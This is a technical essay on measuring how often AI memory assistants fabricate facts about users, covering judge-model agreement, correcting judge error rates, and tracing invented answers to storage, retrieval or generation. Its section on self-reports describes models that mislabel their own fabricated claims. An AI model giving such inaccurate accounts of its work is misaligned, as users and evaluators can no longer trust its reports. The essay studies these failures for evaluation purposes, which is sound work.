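Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, report perfect agreement between a judge and a human annotator. They gave five models ambiguous questions, and the judge labelled each response as either asking for clarification or answering. Only 23 of the 2,695 responses asked for clarification, so a program that labelled every response "answered" would have agreed with the judge more than 99% of the time.

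Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two judges each label 90% of responses "declined". They would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is $0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. If each had labelled half of the responses "declined", chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 91% would give a kappa of 0.82.

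For ENT-310, Ahuja and colleagues took the majority vote of four judges and compared three of them with the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kappa was 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.64 for GPT-oss-120B and 0.61 for Qwen3-235B, while raw agreement was between 91% and 97%. A kappa of 0.61 with raw agreement of at least 91% implies that that pair would agree at least 77% of the time by chance, so the raw percentages overstate how similar the judges are.

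These figures measure agreement between models. Even the highest doesn't show that the council agrees with people, because all four judges could make the same mistake, such as routinely accepting hedged guesses. The council also wasn't fully independent of the test, since Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers for the systems in the main comparison and Opus 4.8 had helped generate the benchmark. The council is better evidence that a ranking doesn't depend on one judge. Ahuja and colleagues found that their system led a rival, HippoRAG2, by 3.5 to 5.8 percentage points under each of the four judges.

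A majority vote among several judges can be less accurate than the best judge alone. Liu and colleagues compared three judges with human labels on 277 responses. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 97.1% of the time, GLM-5 94.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 87.7%, while the majority vote agreed 94.6% of the time. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, the vote should have agreed almost 99% of the time. They evidently tended to make mistakes on the same responses, so the two weaker judges could outvote the best one. An evaluator with some human labels should check whether the vote beats the best single judge before paying for all three.

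### Deliberately wrong answers on LoCoMo

Penfield Labs tested a judge on deliberately wrong answers, whereas human labels show how a judge handles the responses that systems happened to give. The lab generated a wrong answer on the right topic for each of LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions, then graded it with GPT-4o-mini and the prompts from published evaluations. The judge accepted 62.81% of vague answers, which identified the topic but missed every specific detail. It accepted only 10.61% of answers that contained a specific error, such as a wrong name or date.

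Every question in this test had an answer in the conversations, so the judge compared wrong answers with right ones and never had to recognise an abstention or a false premise. Neither percentage therefore estimates how often a judge would pass a fabrication on an unanswerable question. The prompt for such questions would also be different, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024.

The gap between the two percentages is more likely to carry over. Vague answers don't contradict the reference answer the way specific errors do, so a judge that reliably catches "every two weeks" may still accept "You seem to see Dr. Johnson fairly regularly."

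The percentages apply more directly to the answerable half of an evaluation. Suppose a system gives 20 wrong answers to 200 answerable questions, 10 vague and 10 specific. A judge with these error rates would accept about seven of the 20, so the measured wrong-answer rate would be 6.5% instead of 10%.

### Premise corrections and hedged guesses

Most grading difficulties come from replies that do two things at once, such as premise corrections and hedged guesses. If the judge's reference is only "not mentioned", the judge may mistake the £40 in the correction "Ms. Orlova charges £40" for an invented answer and mark the best possible response as wrong. An early version of Liu and colleagues' judge similarly failed to recognise partial abstention, where an agent blocks the dangerous step but completes the safe ones, and they fixed this by adding a rule. In a memory test, the explanation given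 to the judge should include the related fact, and the prompt should instruct the judge to pass correct premise corrections. Ahuja and colleagues had their judges credit such corrections on LoCoMo's adversarial questions.

Hedged guesses cause the opposite error, in which the judge passes a fabricated answer. A judge that follows LongMemEval's abstention prompt could reasonably pass "I have no record of Ms. Petrenko's fee, but it is probably about £40", because the answer does say that the information is missing.

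Goloburda and colleagues have the judge label a response "answered" if it asks for clarification but also clearly gives a concrete answer. Someone testing a model's memory can adapt this rule by telling the judge to count any value given for the requested fact, however tentative, as an answer. The study's perfect agreement is little evidence that the rule works, because the models rarely asked for clarification, so few replies can have combined a request with an answer.

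*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared an automated judge's labels with one person's on 105 responses, classified by how the model had handled a request. The labels matched on 72 of them (68.6%). In 22 of the mismatches, the person had chosen "safe help", meaning help that leaves out the harmful part. The judge labelled 15 of these as compliance, six as refusal and one as a request for clarification. The study attributes part of the disagreement to the treatment of mixed responses. It covers harmful requests, but replies that partly help and partly decline are also hard to classify in a memory test.

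An evaluator also can't reuse a good prompt from another field without adapting it. The prompt in *AGENTABSTAIN* counts warnings and flagged problems as signs of abstention, which suits an agent that stops before making a payment. But a memory system that warns the user and then supplies an invented fee has not abstained.

### Judges that see only the reference answer

A judge that reads the question, the reference and the response can tell whether the response declined, but it usually can't tell whether the rest is true. If a system replies "You haven't mentioned a Ms. Petrenko, but Ms. Orlova charges £60", the judge needs to know that Ms. Orlova actually charges £40 to catch the error.

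Human validation doesn't show whether an LLM judge misses unsupported additions in a response if the annotators see no more than the judge does. For *AMA-Bench* (2026), a memory benchmark for AI agents, at least two annotators labelled each of 300 responses, and the judge matched their final labels 92.67% of the time. The annotators had only the question, the reference answer and the response. The figure is therefore good evidence about how well the judge compares a response with a reference, but not about whether it catches additions that the reference doesn't cover, since the annotators would have missed those too.

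The FalseMemoryRate measure in the evaluation package context_bench also gives the judge the conversation. In one of its examples, the user says they visited Tokyo "last spring" and the system answers "March 2022". The judge should flag the date, because the user never gave one.

The drawback is the amount of text the judge must read. LongMemEval's shorter histories are about 115,000 tokens each, so grading 100 responses would require reading 11.5 million tokens, and the judge might still miss the one relevant message. If the evaluator planned the facts before generating the conversations, they can give the judge that much shorter list of facts instead. Otherwise, they can supply the messages that mention the people and things in the response. For Ms. Petrenko, that means the message about Ms. Orlova's fee and anything else the user said about piano lessons.

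### When a failed judge call counts as a good answer

Sometimes the judge returns nothing because the connection drops or the provider limits requests. By default, context_bench tries again up to three times. If the judge still fails, FalseMemoryRate returns 0.0, the same value it gives a response with no invented facts. This default, described as conservative in the documentation, avoids counting fabrications the judge never confirmed, but it also lowers the measured fabrication rate.

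Suppose a system fabricates on 20 of 200 unanswerable questions, and calls to the judge fail on 30 responses at random. If failed calls are counted as no fabrication, an otherwise perfect judge would flag 17 fabrications on average, and the measured rate would be 8.5% instead of 10%. If someone mistyped the judge's web address, every call would fail and the system would get a perfect score.

The code should instead record a failed call as missing, so the evaluator can rerun it. If some responses still have no label, the evaluator can leave them out and report how many there were. In the example, 17 of the 170 graded responses were fabrications, which is 10%. The evaluator should also calculate the lowest and highest possible rates, which are 8.5% if none of the 30 missing responses were fabrications and 23.5% if all of them were. That range is wide enough that the evaluator needs to repeat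 the run.

An LLM judge may mistake an error message from the memory system for an abstention, because the message contains no invented fact. Liu and colleagues told their judge not to count system errors as abstentions. They also excluded 83 runs that produced no usable response, and found that counting those runs as failures hardly changed the ranking of the models.

### Why a model's own report is no substitute

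It would be cheaper to ask the model that wrote a response whether it had made anything up. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) tested this on 12 models with the MirageBench benchmark. Each model received three facts about a fictional user and wrote texts such as a dating profile or a description of the user's home. It then listed its claims about the user and sorted them into grounded claims, reasonable inferences, stereotypes and fabrications. A separate judge, Claude Opus 4.7, did the same.

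Qwen3-8B labelled 13.0% of its own claims as stereotypes or fabrications, the lowest share of any model, while the judge put the share at 48.7%, the highest. Kimi-K2.5 was at the other end: its own labels gave 58.2% and the judge's gave 43.1%. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the two measures was −0.60, so models that labelled fewer of their own claims this way tended to have higher shares according to the judge.

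The negative relationship is uncertain because there are so few models (95% interval −0.90 to +0.06). But the upper end of the interval is close to zero, so a positive relationship strong enough to make self-reports useful for choosing a model is unlikely. Sun and colleagues suggest that some models label their own claims more strictly than others.

Self-reports worked better within a single model. Sun and colleagues split each model's responses into those that the judge found had more unsupported claims than usual and those with fewer. When one response from each group was compared, the model's self-reports correctly identified the one with more unsupported claims 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could use these self-reports to decide which responses people should check first.

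The judge in this study was better validated than the self-reports. A person who couldn't see the judge's labels or the models' names classified 400 claims and agreed with the judge on whether a claim was supported in 95.0% of cases (kappa 0.90). The overall rates of invention, 35% to 49% of claims, are a poor guide to rates on memory questions, because asking a model to describe an unseen home encourages it to make things up.

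### Testing a judge before relying on it

An evaluator should write the judge's prompt using one set of responses and measure the judge's accuracy on another, because measuring it on the same responses would overstate it. For *AbstentionBench* (2025), researchers labelled 300 responses as full, partial or no abstention, used half to improve the judge, and kept the other half for the final test.

The people who label the responses should see more than the judge does, ideally the list of facts or the results of a search through the history. They shouldn't see the judge's label or the name of the system. At least two people should label each response, with a third to settle disagreements. It helps to report how often they disagreed, since a judge can't do much better than the people it is compared with. The three annotators in *AGENTABSTAIN* were unanimous on 91.5% of the first 200 responses.

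A random sample may contain too few fabrications to test the judge. If a system fabricates 4% of the time, 200 of its responses will include about eight. The evaluator can include more by sampling according to the judge's first label, as *AbstentionBench* did, but then has to weight the results. Suppose the judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses as fabrications. People label all 100 and a random 90 of the remaining 900. They find 60 fabrications among the flagged responses and two among the others. Each of those two stands for 10 responses, so the judge missed about 20 fabrications and caught 60 of about 80, or 75%. Without the weighting, it would seem to have caught 60 of 62, or 97%.

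Planted replies can then test particular weaknesses. The evaluator writes several replies to each question, so the correct label is known in advance. For the question about Ms. Petrenko's fee, they could look like this:

| Planted reply | Correct label | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| "Ms. Petrenko charges £40." | Wrong specific answer | Accepting a real fact about someone else |
| "She charges about what you'd expect for a piano teacher." | Vague hedge | Accepting an answer that says almost nothing |
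| "I have no record of that, but it's probably £40." | Hedge with a guess | Accepting any reply that admits ignorance |
| "You haven't mentioned a Ms. Petrenko. Ms. Orlova charges £40." | Premise correction | Rejecting the best response |
| "You haven't mentioned a Ms. Petrenko. Ms. Orlova charges £60." | Abstention with an unsupported claim | Checking only whether the reply declines |
| An error message or no text | No label | Counting a malfunction as an abstention |

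Fifty questions with six replies each make 300 tests, and nobody has to label them afterwards. The evaluator should check the judge's accuracy on each kind of reply separately, because the judge could fail completely on one kind and still have a high average. If the judge passes most of the hedged guesses, its prompt needs another rule.

The evaluator needs the human labels on real responses to measure the judge's overall accuracy. Planted replies can't be used for this, since real systems won't produce the six kinds of reply in equal numbers.

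### Correcting the rate for the judge's errors

With those labels, an evaluator can estimate the true fabrication rate from the one the judge reports. The calculation needs two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of real fabrications that it flags. Its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of other responses that it correctly leaves alone. If the true rate is $\theta$, the judge will report

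$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

The first term is the fabrications it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to LLM judges.

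Suppose the judge reports a fabrication rate of 8%, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. Then

$$\theta = \frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.85} \approx 3.5\%.$$

In a test with 1,000 responses, about 35 would be real fabrications, and the judge would flag 32 of them. It would also wrongly flag 48 of the other 965. In total it would flag 80 responses, or 8%, but most of those would not be fabrications.

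When fabrications are rare, the result depends heavily on specificity. The table keeps the observed rate at 8% and the sensitivity at 0.90.

| Specificity | Corrected fabrication rate |
|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0% |
| 0.93 | 1.2% |
| 0.95 | 3.5% |
| 0.97 | 5.7% |
| 0.99 | 7.9% |

Sensitivity matters much less here. With specificity at 0.95, lowering sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 raises the corrected rate only from 3.5% to 4.0%.

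If the evaluator estimated specificity from 200 responses and the judge graded 190 of them correctly, the 95% interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.97. The corrected rate could be from zero to about 6%, even before allowing for the limited number of test questions. Estimating specificity to within one percentage point would take about 1,800 human labels.

Having people read every response the judge flagged usually takes less work. In the example, they would read 80 responses and find about 32 real fabrications. Dividing 32 by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives about 35 again, and the evaluator no longer needs to know the specificity.

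The formula can also give a negative rate when the judge flags fewer responses than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviews of the same paper made similar points, and set negative results to zero. In a memory test, a zero produced this way may only mean that the judge is too inaccurate to measure such a low rate, so it doesn't show that the system never fabricates.

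The same study calculated its intervals by simulation. In each of 10,000 rounds, it drew a new sample of papers, varied the sensitivity and specificity within their sampling error, and reapplied the formula. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. Someone evaluating memory can do the same by resampling users instead of papers.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.60 each, the denominator is 0.20, and an error of one point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by five. The study also considers a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge to refine them. In its simplest form,

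$$\text{estimate} = \text{human rate on the labelled sample} + (\text{judge's rate on the rest} - \text{judge's rate on the sample}).$$

If people find fabrications in 4% of a random sample, and the judge flags 9% of that sample and 8% of the remaining responses, the estimate is 4% + (8% − 9%) = 3%. The full method multiplies the difference in brackets by a weight chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible.

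An evaluator comparing several systems can measure the judge's accuracy once and use it for all of them only if the judge's error rates are the same on each system. Suppose the judge flags 8% of responses as fabricated for both System A and System B, with a specificity of 0.95 for each. It catches 95% of A's fabrications, which are stated plainly, but only 60% of B's, which are hedged. The corrected fabrication rates are 3.3% for A and 5.5% for B, but an evaluator who had labelled only A's responses would report 3.3% for both.

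## Tracing an invented answer to storage, retrieval or generation

A fabrication rate measures how often a system invents answers, but a developer can't tell from it which part of the system to repair. In the piano example, suppose the assistant says that Ms. Petrenko charges £40 a lesson, which is Ms. Orlova's fee. The mistake could have occurred in storage, retrieval or generation, and the reply would look the same in all three cases.

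### Three routes to the same £40

The extraction step may have written "Ms. Petrenko charges £40 a lesson" into the store. This can happen if the assistant once got the teacher's name wrong and the user didn't correct it. Retrieval then finds the entry, and the model repeats it accurately.

Or the store may hold two true entries, "The user's piano teacher charges £40 a lesson" and "Ms. Orlova is the user's piano teacher". If retrieval returns only the entry about the fee, the model doesn't see the teacher's name, so it has little reason to doubt that the teacher is Ms. Petrenko.

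Finally, the model may receive the entry "Ms. Orlova charges £40 a lesson" intact and still give £40 as Ms. Petrenko's price. It could even produce £40 with no relevant entry, because that is a plausible price for a lesson.

An answer that repeats a false memory entry is still a fabrication, but a judge that compares the answer only with the retrieved entries would pass it. A product that lists sources beneath its replies would list the false entry as support. In an example from Chen and colleagues' HaluMem, an assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark supported the user. The user's reply names Linda and Joseph, but the extracted memory names Mark. If the user later asks who supported them, a model that relies on that memory will answer with Mark's name.

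A memory system can also merge two true facts into a false one. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where Mem0 had stored that a man called Dave went to a car show "last weekend". When Dave later mentioned a different visit, Mem0 changed the old entry to "last Friday", so the store contained one visit instead of two.

### Four checks, in order

To find the source of an invented answer, the evaluator needs the full contents of the store, the retrieved entries and the exact prompt the model received.

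The evaluator first searches the whole store, not just the ten entries closest to the question, for the name in the question and the invented value ("Petrenko" and "£40" in the example). The evaluator then compares every match with the conversation history. A false entry is a likely cause of the invented answer, but only if retrieval returned it.

The next check is to read what retrieval did return. This shows whether a false entry reached the model, and whether a true one arrived without the detail that would have prevented the mistake, such as Ms. Orlova's name. It doesn't prove that the model used any particular entry.

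The third check is therefore an experiment in which the evaluator replaces the retrieved entries with verified evidence and keeps the model, the question and the rest of the prompt the same. For an answerable question, the evidence is the message that contains the answer. An unanswerable question has no such message, so the evaluator supplies the closest true facts, in this case that Ms. Orlova is the user's piano teacher and charges £40. The model should correct the premise. If it still gives a price for Ms. Petrenko, better storage and retrieval would not have prevented the fabrication.

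The last check is to run the same prompt with no memories in it. Any specific answer must then come from the model's training, a guess or the wording of the prompt. Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) recorded an answer from training in *MemFail*. A conversation had stated that fortune cookies originated in Los Angeles, but retrieval returned nothing and the model answered San Francisco. They classed this as a storage failure. That is a fair description of how the Los Angeles claim was lost, but the answer San Francisco came from the model's training.

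The table gives the usual meaning of each pattern in the piano example.

| In the store | Retrieved | Reply with verified evidence | Reply with no memory | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ms. Petrenko charges £40" | The false entry | Corrects the premise | Declines | Storage |
| True entries for the fee and the name | The fee without the name | Corrects the premise | Declines | Retrieval |
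| "Ms. Orlova charges £40" | The true entry | "£40" | Declines | Generation, borrowing a real fact about someone else |
| "Ms. Orlova charges £40" | The true entry among many others | Corrects the premise | Declines | Retrieval and generation together |
| No false entry | Nothing relevant | Gives a price | Gives a price | Generation, from a guess or pressure in the prompt |

A model may answer differently each time, so the evaluator should repeat each run and compare rates. Suppose the system answers £40 in 18 of 20 normal runs, while the model answers £40 in one of 20 runs with verified evidence and in none with no memory. If the evaluator also finds the false Petrenko entry in the store and at the top of the retrieved list, the results match the storage pattern.

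To confirm the cause, the evaluator deletes the false entry and runs the normal system again. If the count falls from 18 to one or two, the false entry was the cause. If it falls only to 12, the remaining entries are also misleading the model, a second fault that the false entry had masked.

When several steps contribute, the evaluator needs a rule for assigning the error. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest faulty operation that was decisive, meaning that the answer would have been right if that operation had worked and every later step had worked perfectly. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the set of decisive faulty operations and $t_o$ for the time at which operation $o$ ran, the cause is

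$$o^* = \underset{o \in \mathcal{D}}{\arg\min}\; t_o.$$

By this rule, the false Petrenko entry is a storage error, because even a perfect model could not have detected it. If retrieval returns the true entry about Ms. Orlova, the error is a generation error, because a careful model would use that entry to correct the user. Most near-miss fabrications from a clean store will count as generation errors for the same reason. A developer may still find it easier to add a check between retrieval and generation than to change the model.

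### What HaluMem found in the stores

HaluMem inspects memory stores at scale. Chen and colleagues planned the lives of 20 fictional users and generated their conversations with an assistant, about 160,000 tokens per user in the medium version and a million in the long one. They drew nearly 15,000 reference memories from these plans to compare with what each memory system stored. The simulated assistant also makes 2,648 plausible but false claims about the users, who do not confirm them. After each session that contained reference memories or questions, GPT-4o graded the system's new entries, its changes to old entries and its answers.

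The table gives the main results for the medium version. "False claims saved" is 100% minus the published share of false claims that each system ignored. Zep has no figures for extraction because its interface doesn't list the memories from a given session.

| System | True facts saved | Accuracy of entries | False claims saved | Updates correct | Answers correct | Answers hallucinated | Answers omitted |
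|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 44.3% | 24.5% | 54.7% | 19.3% | 26.1% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |

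Mem0 saved about the same share of the assistant's false claims as of the users' true facts. MemOS, which several members of the HaluMem team also helped to develop, saved the largest share of both. Memobase saved the smallest share of false claims, but it saved so little of anything that this is weak evidence that it can filter them out. The long version of HaluMem supports this reading, because Mem0 saved only 12% of the false claims there, but its share of true facts fell to 3%.

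Wrong updates were under 2% for every system. This is weak reassurance, because most systems missed more than half of the updates they should have made (Mem0 missed 74%), and a system can't get an update wrong if it doesn't attempt it. A missed update leaves the old value in the store, so an answer that repeats it is again faithful to the store but out of date.

The column for hallucinated answers covers all 3,467 questions, so it is not a fabrication rate. Only 828 of them are "memory boundary" questions, which ask about details the user never mentioned. Another 769 are "memory conflict" questions, which contradict a known fact and require the system to correct the error. The judge counts both specific answers to boundary questions and wrong answers to ordinary questions as hallucinations.

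Chen and colleagues report that all the systems did comparatively well on boundary and conflict questions, and worse on questions that required several facts or the latest value. GPT-4o wrote all the answers. Its prompts, like Mem0's LoCoMo prompt, had no instruction for missing information, but it evidently still declined fairly often.

Chen and colleagues conclude that errors in extraction and updating carry through to the answers. Their comparison of the two versions supports this for missing answers, but much less clearly for invented ones. When the share of facts Mem0 saved fell from 43% to 3%, omissions rose from 28% to 55% of its answers, while hallucinations fell from 19% to 17%. For the graph version of Mem0, omissions rose from 26% to 46% and hallucinations from 19% to 22%. Losing nearly all the stored facts mostly turned correct answers into declines or incomplete replies. A false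 entry is probably more dangerous than a missing one, though HaluMem doesn't report how many wrong answers came from false entries.

HaluMem also doesn't score retrieval separately. To check an update, the evaluation searches the store and reads the ten closest entries, so a correct update that ranks eleventh counts as missing. Deng and colleagues criticise this reliance on retrieval and add that HaluMem cannot identify the operation that introduced an error.

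### Where errors arose in MemFail and MemTrace

Garg and colleagues separate retrieval from the other steps. They gave four memory systems short texts, each designed to strain a particular step, and had GPT-5-mini answer questions from the retrieved entries. For each fact a question needed, a judge checked whether the memory store held any trace of it, whether the important details had survived, whether retrieval had returned it and whether the model had used it. The first check that failed determined the type of error.

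The results depended heavily on the task. When a question required a chain of linked facts, retrieval usually missed some of the links. When a fact came with a condition, the systems tended to leave out the condition while summarising. In one text, a character called Thorne starts building clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved entries described the automatons and a motivation chart but not the threshold, so the model hedged when asked about a motivation of 5.

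In another task, about half of the 300 questions were unanswerable. The system read an essay about one person, such as Yuki Tanaka, who refuses to eat shellfish, and was then asked about someone else, as in "Does Noah Brooks eat shellfish?" All four systems did well on these questions. But when Garg and colleagues raised the number of retrieved entries from 5 towards 20, the model made more mistakes. It sometimes said it didn't remember the person and then answered from someone else's habits. On the other tasks, generation errors stayed rare as the number of entries grew.

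Garg and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the answering model rather than the memory systems. That fits the rule for assigning errors, but the extra entries clearly contributed, and a developer could reduce the problem by retrieving fewer. The judge's accuracy on generation errors is unknown. People checked 364 of its classifications and agreed with 98.4% of them, but the sample contained no generation errors.

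Garg and colleagues also tested a store that keeps every conversation word for word, so it can't lose or distort anything when saving it. It often beat at least one of the four memory systems but almost never all of them, because removing the summaries made retrieval harder. An evaluator can repeat a test with a verbatim store as an extra diagnostic. If the system still invents the answer, a badly extracted fact isn't needed to explain it. The answer could still come from a false claim the assistant made in the conversation, because a verbatim store preserves that too.

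MemTrace starts from real failures of four systems on existing benchmarks. Deng and colleagues added code to each system to record every operation with its inputs and outputs. One system kept as much of the history as fitted in a 32,000-token context window, one retrieved chunks of the original text, and the other two were Mem0 and EverMemOS. Three annotators examined each failure, and the final set has 40 failures from each system.

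Retrieval errors were frequent in all three systems that used retrieval, partly because each returned only ten entries. Mem0 had the widest variety of errors, since it also rewrites old memories. In every system, the model sometimes received all the evidence it needed and still answered wrongly.

While collecting these 160 failures, the annotators found 67 others that came from mistakes in the benchmarks' questions or answers, and three that came from the judge. These 70 made up 30% of the failures they labelled. An evaluator should therefore confirm that the history lacks the fact and that the response is a fabrication before tracing an invented answer.

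Tracing is also hard to do consistently. Pairs of annotators disagreed on 3% to 46% of the cases they had both labelled. An automated method using GPT-5.4 identified the right type of error in 54% of cases and the exact operation in 38%, although it did better on Mem0 (70% and 59%).

Even imperfect tracing can help with repairs. Deng and colleagues used it to choose which of Mem0's prompts an optimiser should rewrite, and Mem0's score on seven LoCoMo conversations rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. When the same optimiser rewrote the prompts without tracing, the score fell to 44.7%.

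MemTrace leaves out unanswerable questions because they have no source message from which to start tracing. Its results therefore cover only errors on answerable questions, and fabrications on unanswerable ones may have quite a different mix of causes. Tracing can instead start from the content of the invented answer. In a test on answerable questions, Deng and colleagues added the system's wrong answer to the search query, and the share of source messages among the top eight results rose from 59.5% to 62.2%. This small gain came from Mem0 and EverMemOS, while the other two systems did worse. In the piano example, a search for "£40" should lead straight to Ms. Orlova.

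### Why a model answers beyond its evidence

If the model still invents an answer when given verified evidence, the fault lies in generation. *Sufficient Context*, a 2024 study of models that are now old, separated questions by whether the retrieved text was enough to answer them. When it wasn't, the models abstained more often but also hallucinated more often, and the smallest model, Gemma 27B, had particular trouble avoiding hallucinations. Even with sufficient text, the models usually hallucinated more often than they abstained.

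The models in that study also answered many questions correctly without sufficient text, which is possible when the answer is a public fact. Personal details, such as what a user's piano teacher charges, are not public, so a model that answers questions about them without sufficient text will almost always fabricate.

A study from 2026 looked inside models for the point at which they decide to answer. Nguyen and colleagues examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using questions with no known answer, passages that lack the answer, and multi-step questions with a supporting document removed. Before a model writes its first token, it assigns a score to every token it could write. Some tokens typically begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and the study treats all others as the start of an answer. With $z_c$ for the highest score among the answering tokens and $z_a$ for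 the highest among the abstaining ones, the margin is

$$\Delta = z_c - z_a.$$

A positive margin means that the model leans towards answering. The sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases.

A randomly chosen answerable question had a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the models contain some information about which questions they can answer. Yet on average 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or above, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

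Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the components that control the margin by learning which ones could be switched off. In the median model, 5.2% of components mattered. Those that favour answering tend to be in earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in later ones. When a model correctly abstained, the margin rose through roughly the first 80% of the layers and then dropped sharply. When it wrongly answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the late correction was too weak to reverse it.

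Strengthening the abstaining components to up to three times their normal strength reduced wrong answers to unanswerable questions from about 30% to 20%, but raised false declines from 32% to 42%. Removing the answering components made the models answer more questions rather than fewer, and made the margin much worse at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The answering components seem to carry part of the information that the model needs to tell the two apart, so it is incomplete to say that early components promote answering and late ones suppress it.

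A small classifier made better use of the same signals by considering each component's contribution separately, whereas the model's own margin adds them together. The classifier raised the share of correct decisions about whether to answer from 69% to 81% and cut false declines from 32% to 13%. It also improved decisions on two datasets it hadn't seen, and the method worked on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. When a model of this kind invents an answer, its internal signals may contain usable evidence that it should have declined.

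None of the questions concerned a user's past conversations, and the models are much smaller than those behind the leading assistants. The method also requires access to a model's internal activations, which companies that sell closed models generally don't provide. With an open model, an evaluator could also measure the margin in the diagnostic runs. If the margin rises when the prompt includes the entry about Ms. Orlova, that entry is pushing the model towards an answer, even in runs where the model still declines.

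## How an explicit abstention path works

Few developers can adjust a model's internal margin between answering and abstaining, so most put a rule for declining in the system around the model. The rule can go in the prompt, the retrieval step, the memory store, the code that accepts a final action, or a check on the drafted answer. Developers can also train the model to decline. With several of these designs, the model still answers a question about Dr. Johnson when the user has mentioned only Dr. Smith.

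### An instruction to decline

The simplest abstention path is an instruction in the prompt. Jawaid and colleagues tell REMORA's model to answer only from the retrieved memories, to "say that the memory is not available" if the answer isn't there, and not to invent personal details. This requires no change to the store or to retrieval, but the model must follow instructions.

Software can't easily tell a refusal from an answer in free text. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) therefore has the model fill in four fields: a decision ("answer" or "abstain"), the answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and the reasoning. If the context doesn't contain enough information, the model must choose "abstain" and leave the answer empty. An application can then show a fixed message whenever the decision is "abstain", which keeps hedged guesses such as "probably £40" from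 reaching the user.

The instruction tells the model to check whether the context is *sufficient*, but a false passage can pass that check. Setiawan gave small models the same questions with different passages. The models nearly always declined when the passages were on topic but lacked the answer. They often answered when one passage contained a planted error, such as another person's name in place of the singer Tami Lynn's. Similarly, an instruction about missing information gives a model no reason to doubt a false entry in its memory store, such as one saying that Ms. Petrenko charges £40.

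The Dr. Smith entry is a different problem because it is true and looks as if it contains the answer, but doesn't. *When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) found that models became less likely to say something was never mentioned when a better ranking method gave them more relevant-looking text. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) records the opposite error, in which models decline to answer even though the text they were given contains the answer. A more forceful instruction could make that error more common.

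### A threshold on retrieval scores

If the best match scores below a threshold, the system discards the results and replies that it has no record. Jawaid and colleagues consider this a stronger guarantee than an instruction to abstain, because it doesn't depend on the model that writes the answer. REMORA's published algorithm includes a threshold, but the software doesn't apply one yet.

The threshold has to apply to a raw score. REMORA, like many systems, merges several ranked lists with a formula called reciprocal rank fusion:

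$$S(m) = \sum_{s} \frac{1}{60 + r_s(m)}$$

Here $r_s(m)$ is the position of entry $m$ in list $s$. The first entry in the embedding list contributes 1/61 whether its cosine similarity is 0.9 or 0.1, so the merged score is a poor measure of how good the match is.

MemX, a memory system for assistants that run on the user's own machine, checks the raw cosine instead. As Sun (2026), in *MemX*, describes the rule, the system returns nothing when

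$$K = \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad v_{\max} < 0.50,$$

where $K$ is the set of entries found by keyword search and $v_{\max}$ is the highest cosine similarity. The keyword condition protects questions that share a word with the right entry but have a low similarity score. Four of Sun's test questions show how the rule behaves.

| Subject of the question | Keyword match | Highest similarity | Answer in the store | What MemX does |
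|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's job | No | 0.504 | Yes | Returns entries |
| A past incident | Yes | 0.490 | Yes | Returns entries |
| The user's favourite gym brand | No | 0.453 | No | Returns nothing |
| The cloud region a client requires | No | 0.621 | No | Returns entries by mistake |

Any similarity threshold low enough to let the job question through also lets the cloud-region question through. The store contained no cloud region, but it contained a policy about local storage, which shares much of the question's vocabulary.

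"How often do I see Dr. Johnson?" would probably pass too. Suppose this question has a similarity of 0.80 to the entry about Dr. Smith's fortnightly sessions, and the same question about Dr. Smith has 0.84. A threshold of 0.82 would separate the two questions, but it would also reject many questions the memory can answer whose wording is further from the stored entry, such as "When do I usually have therapy?" If the keyword search counts "Dr." as a match, $K$ isn't empty, so MemX's rule can't fire at any similarity, and the model receives the Dr. Smith entries as it would without a threshold.

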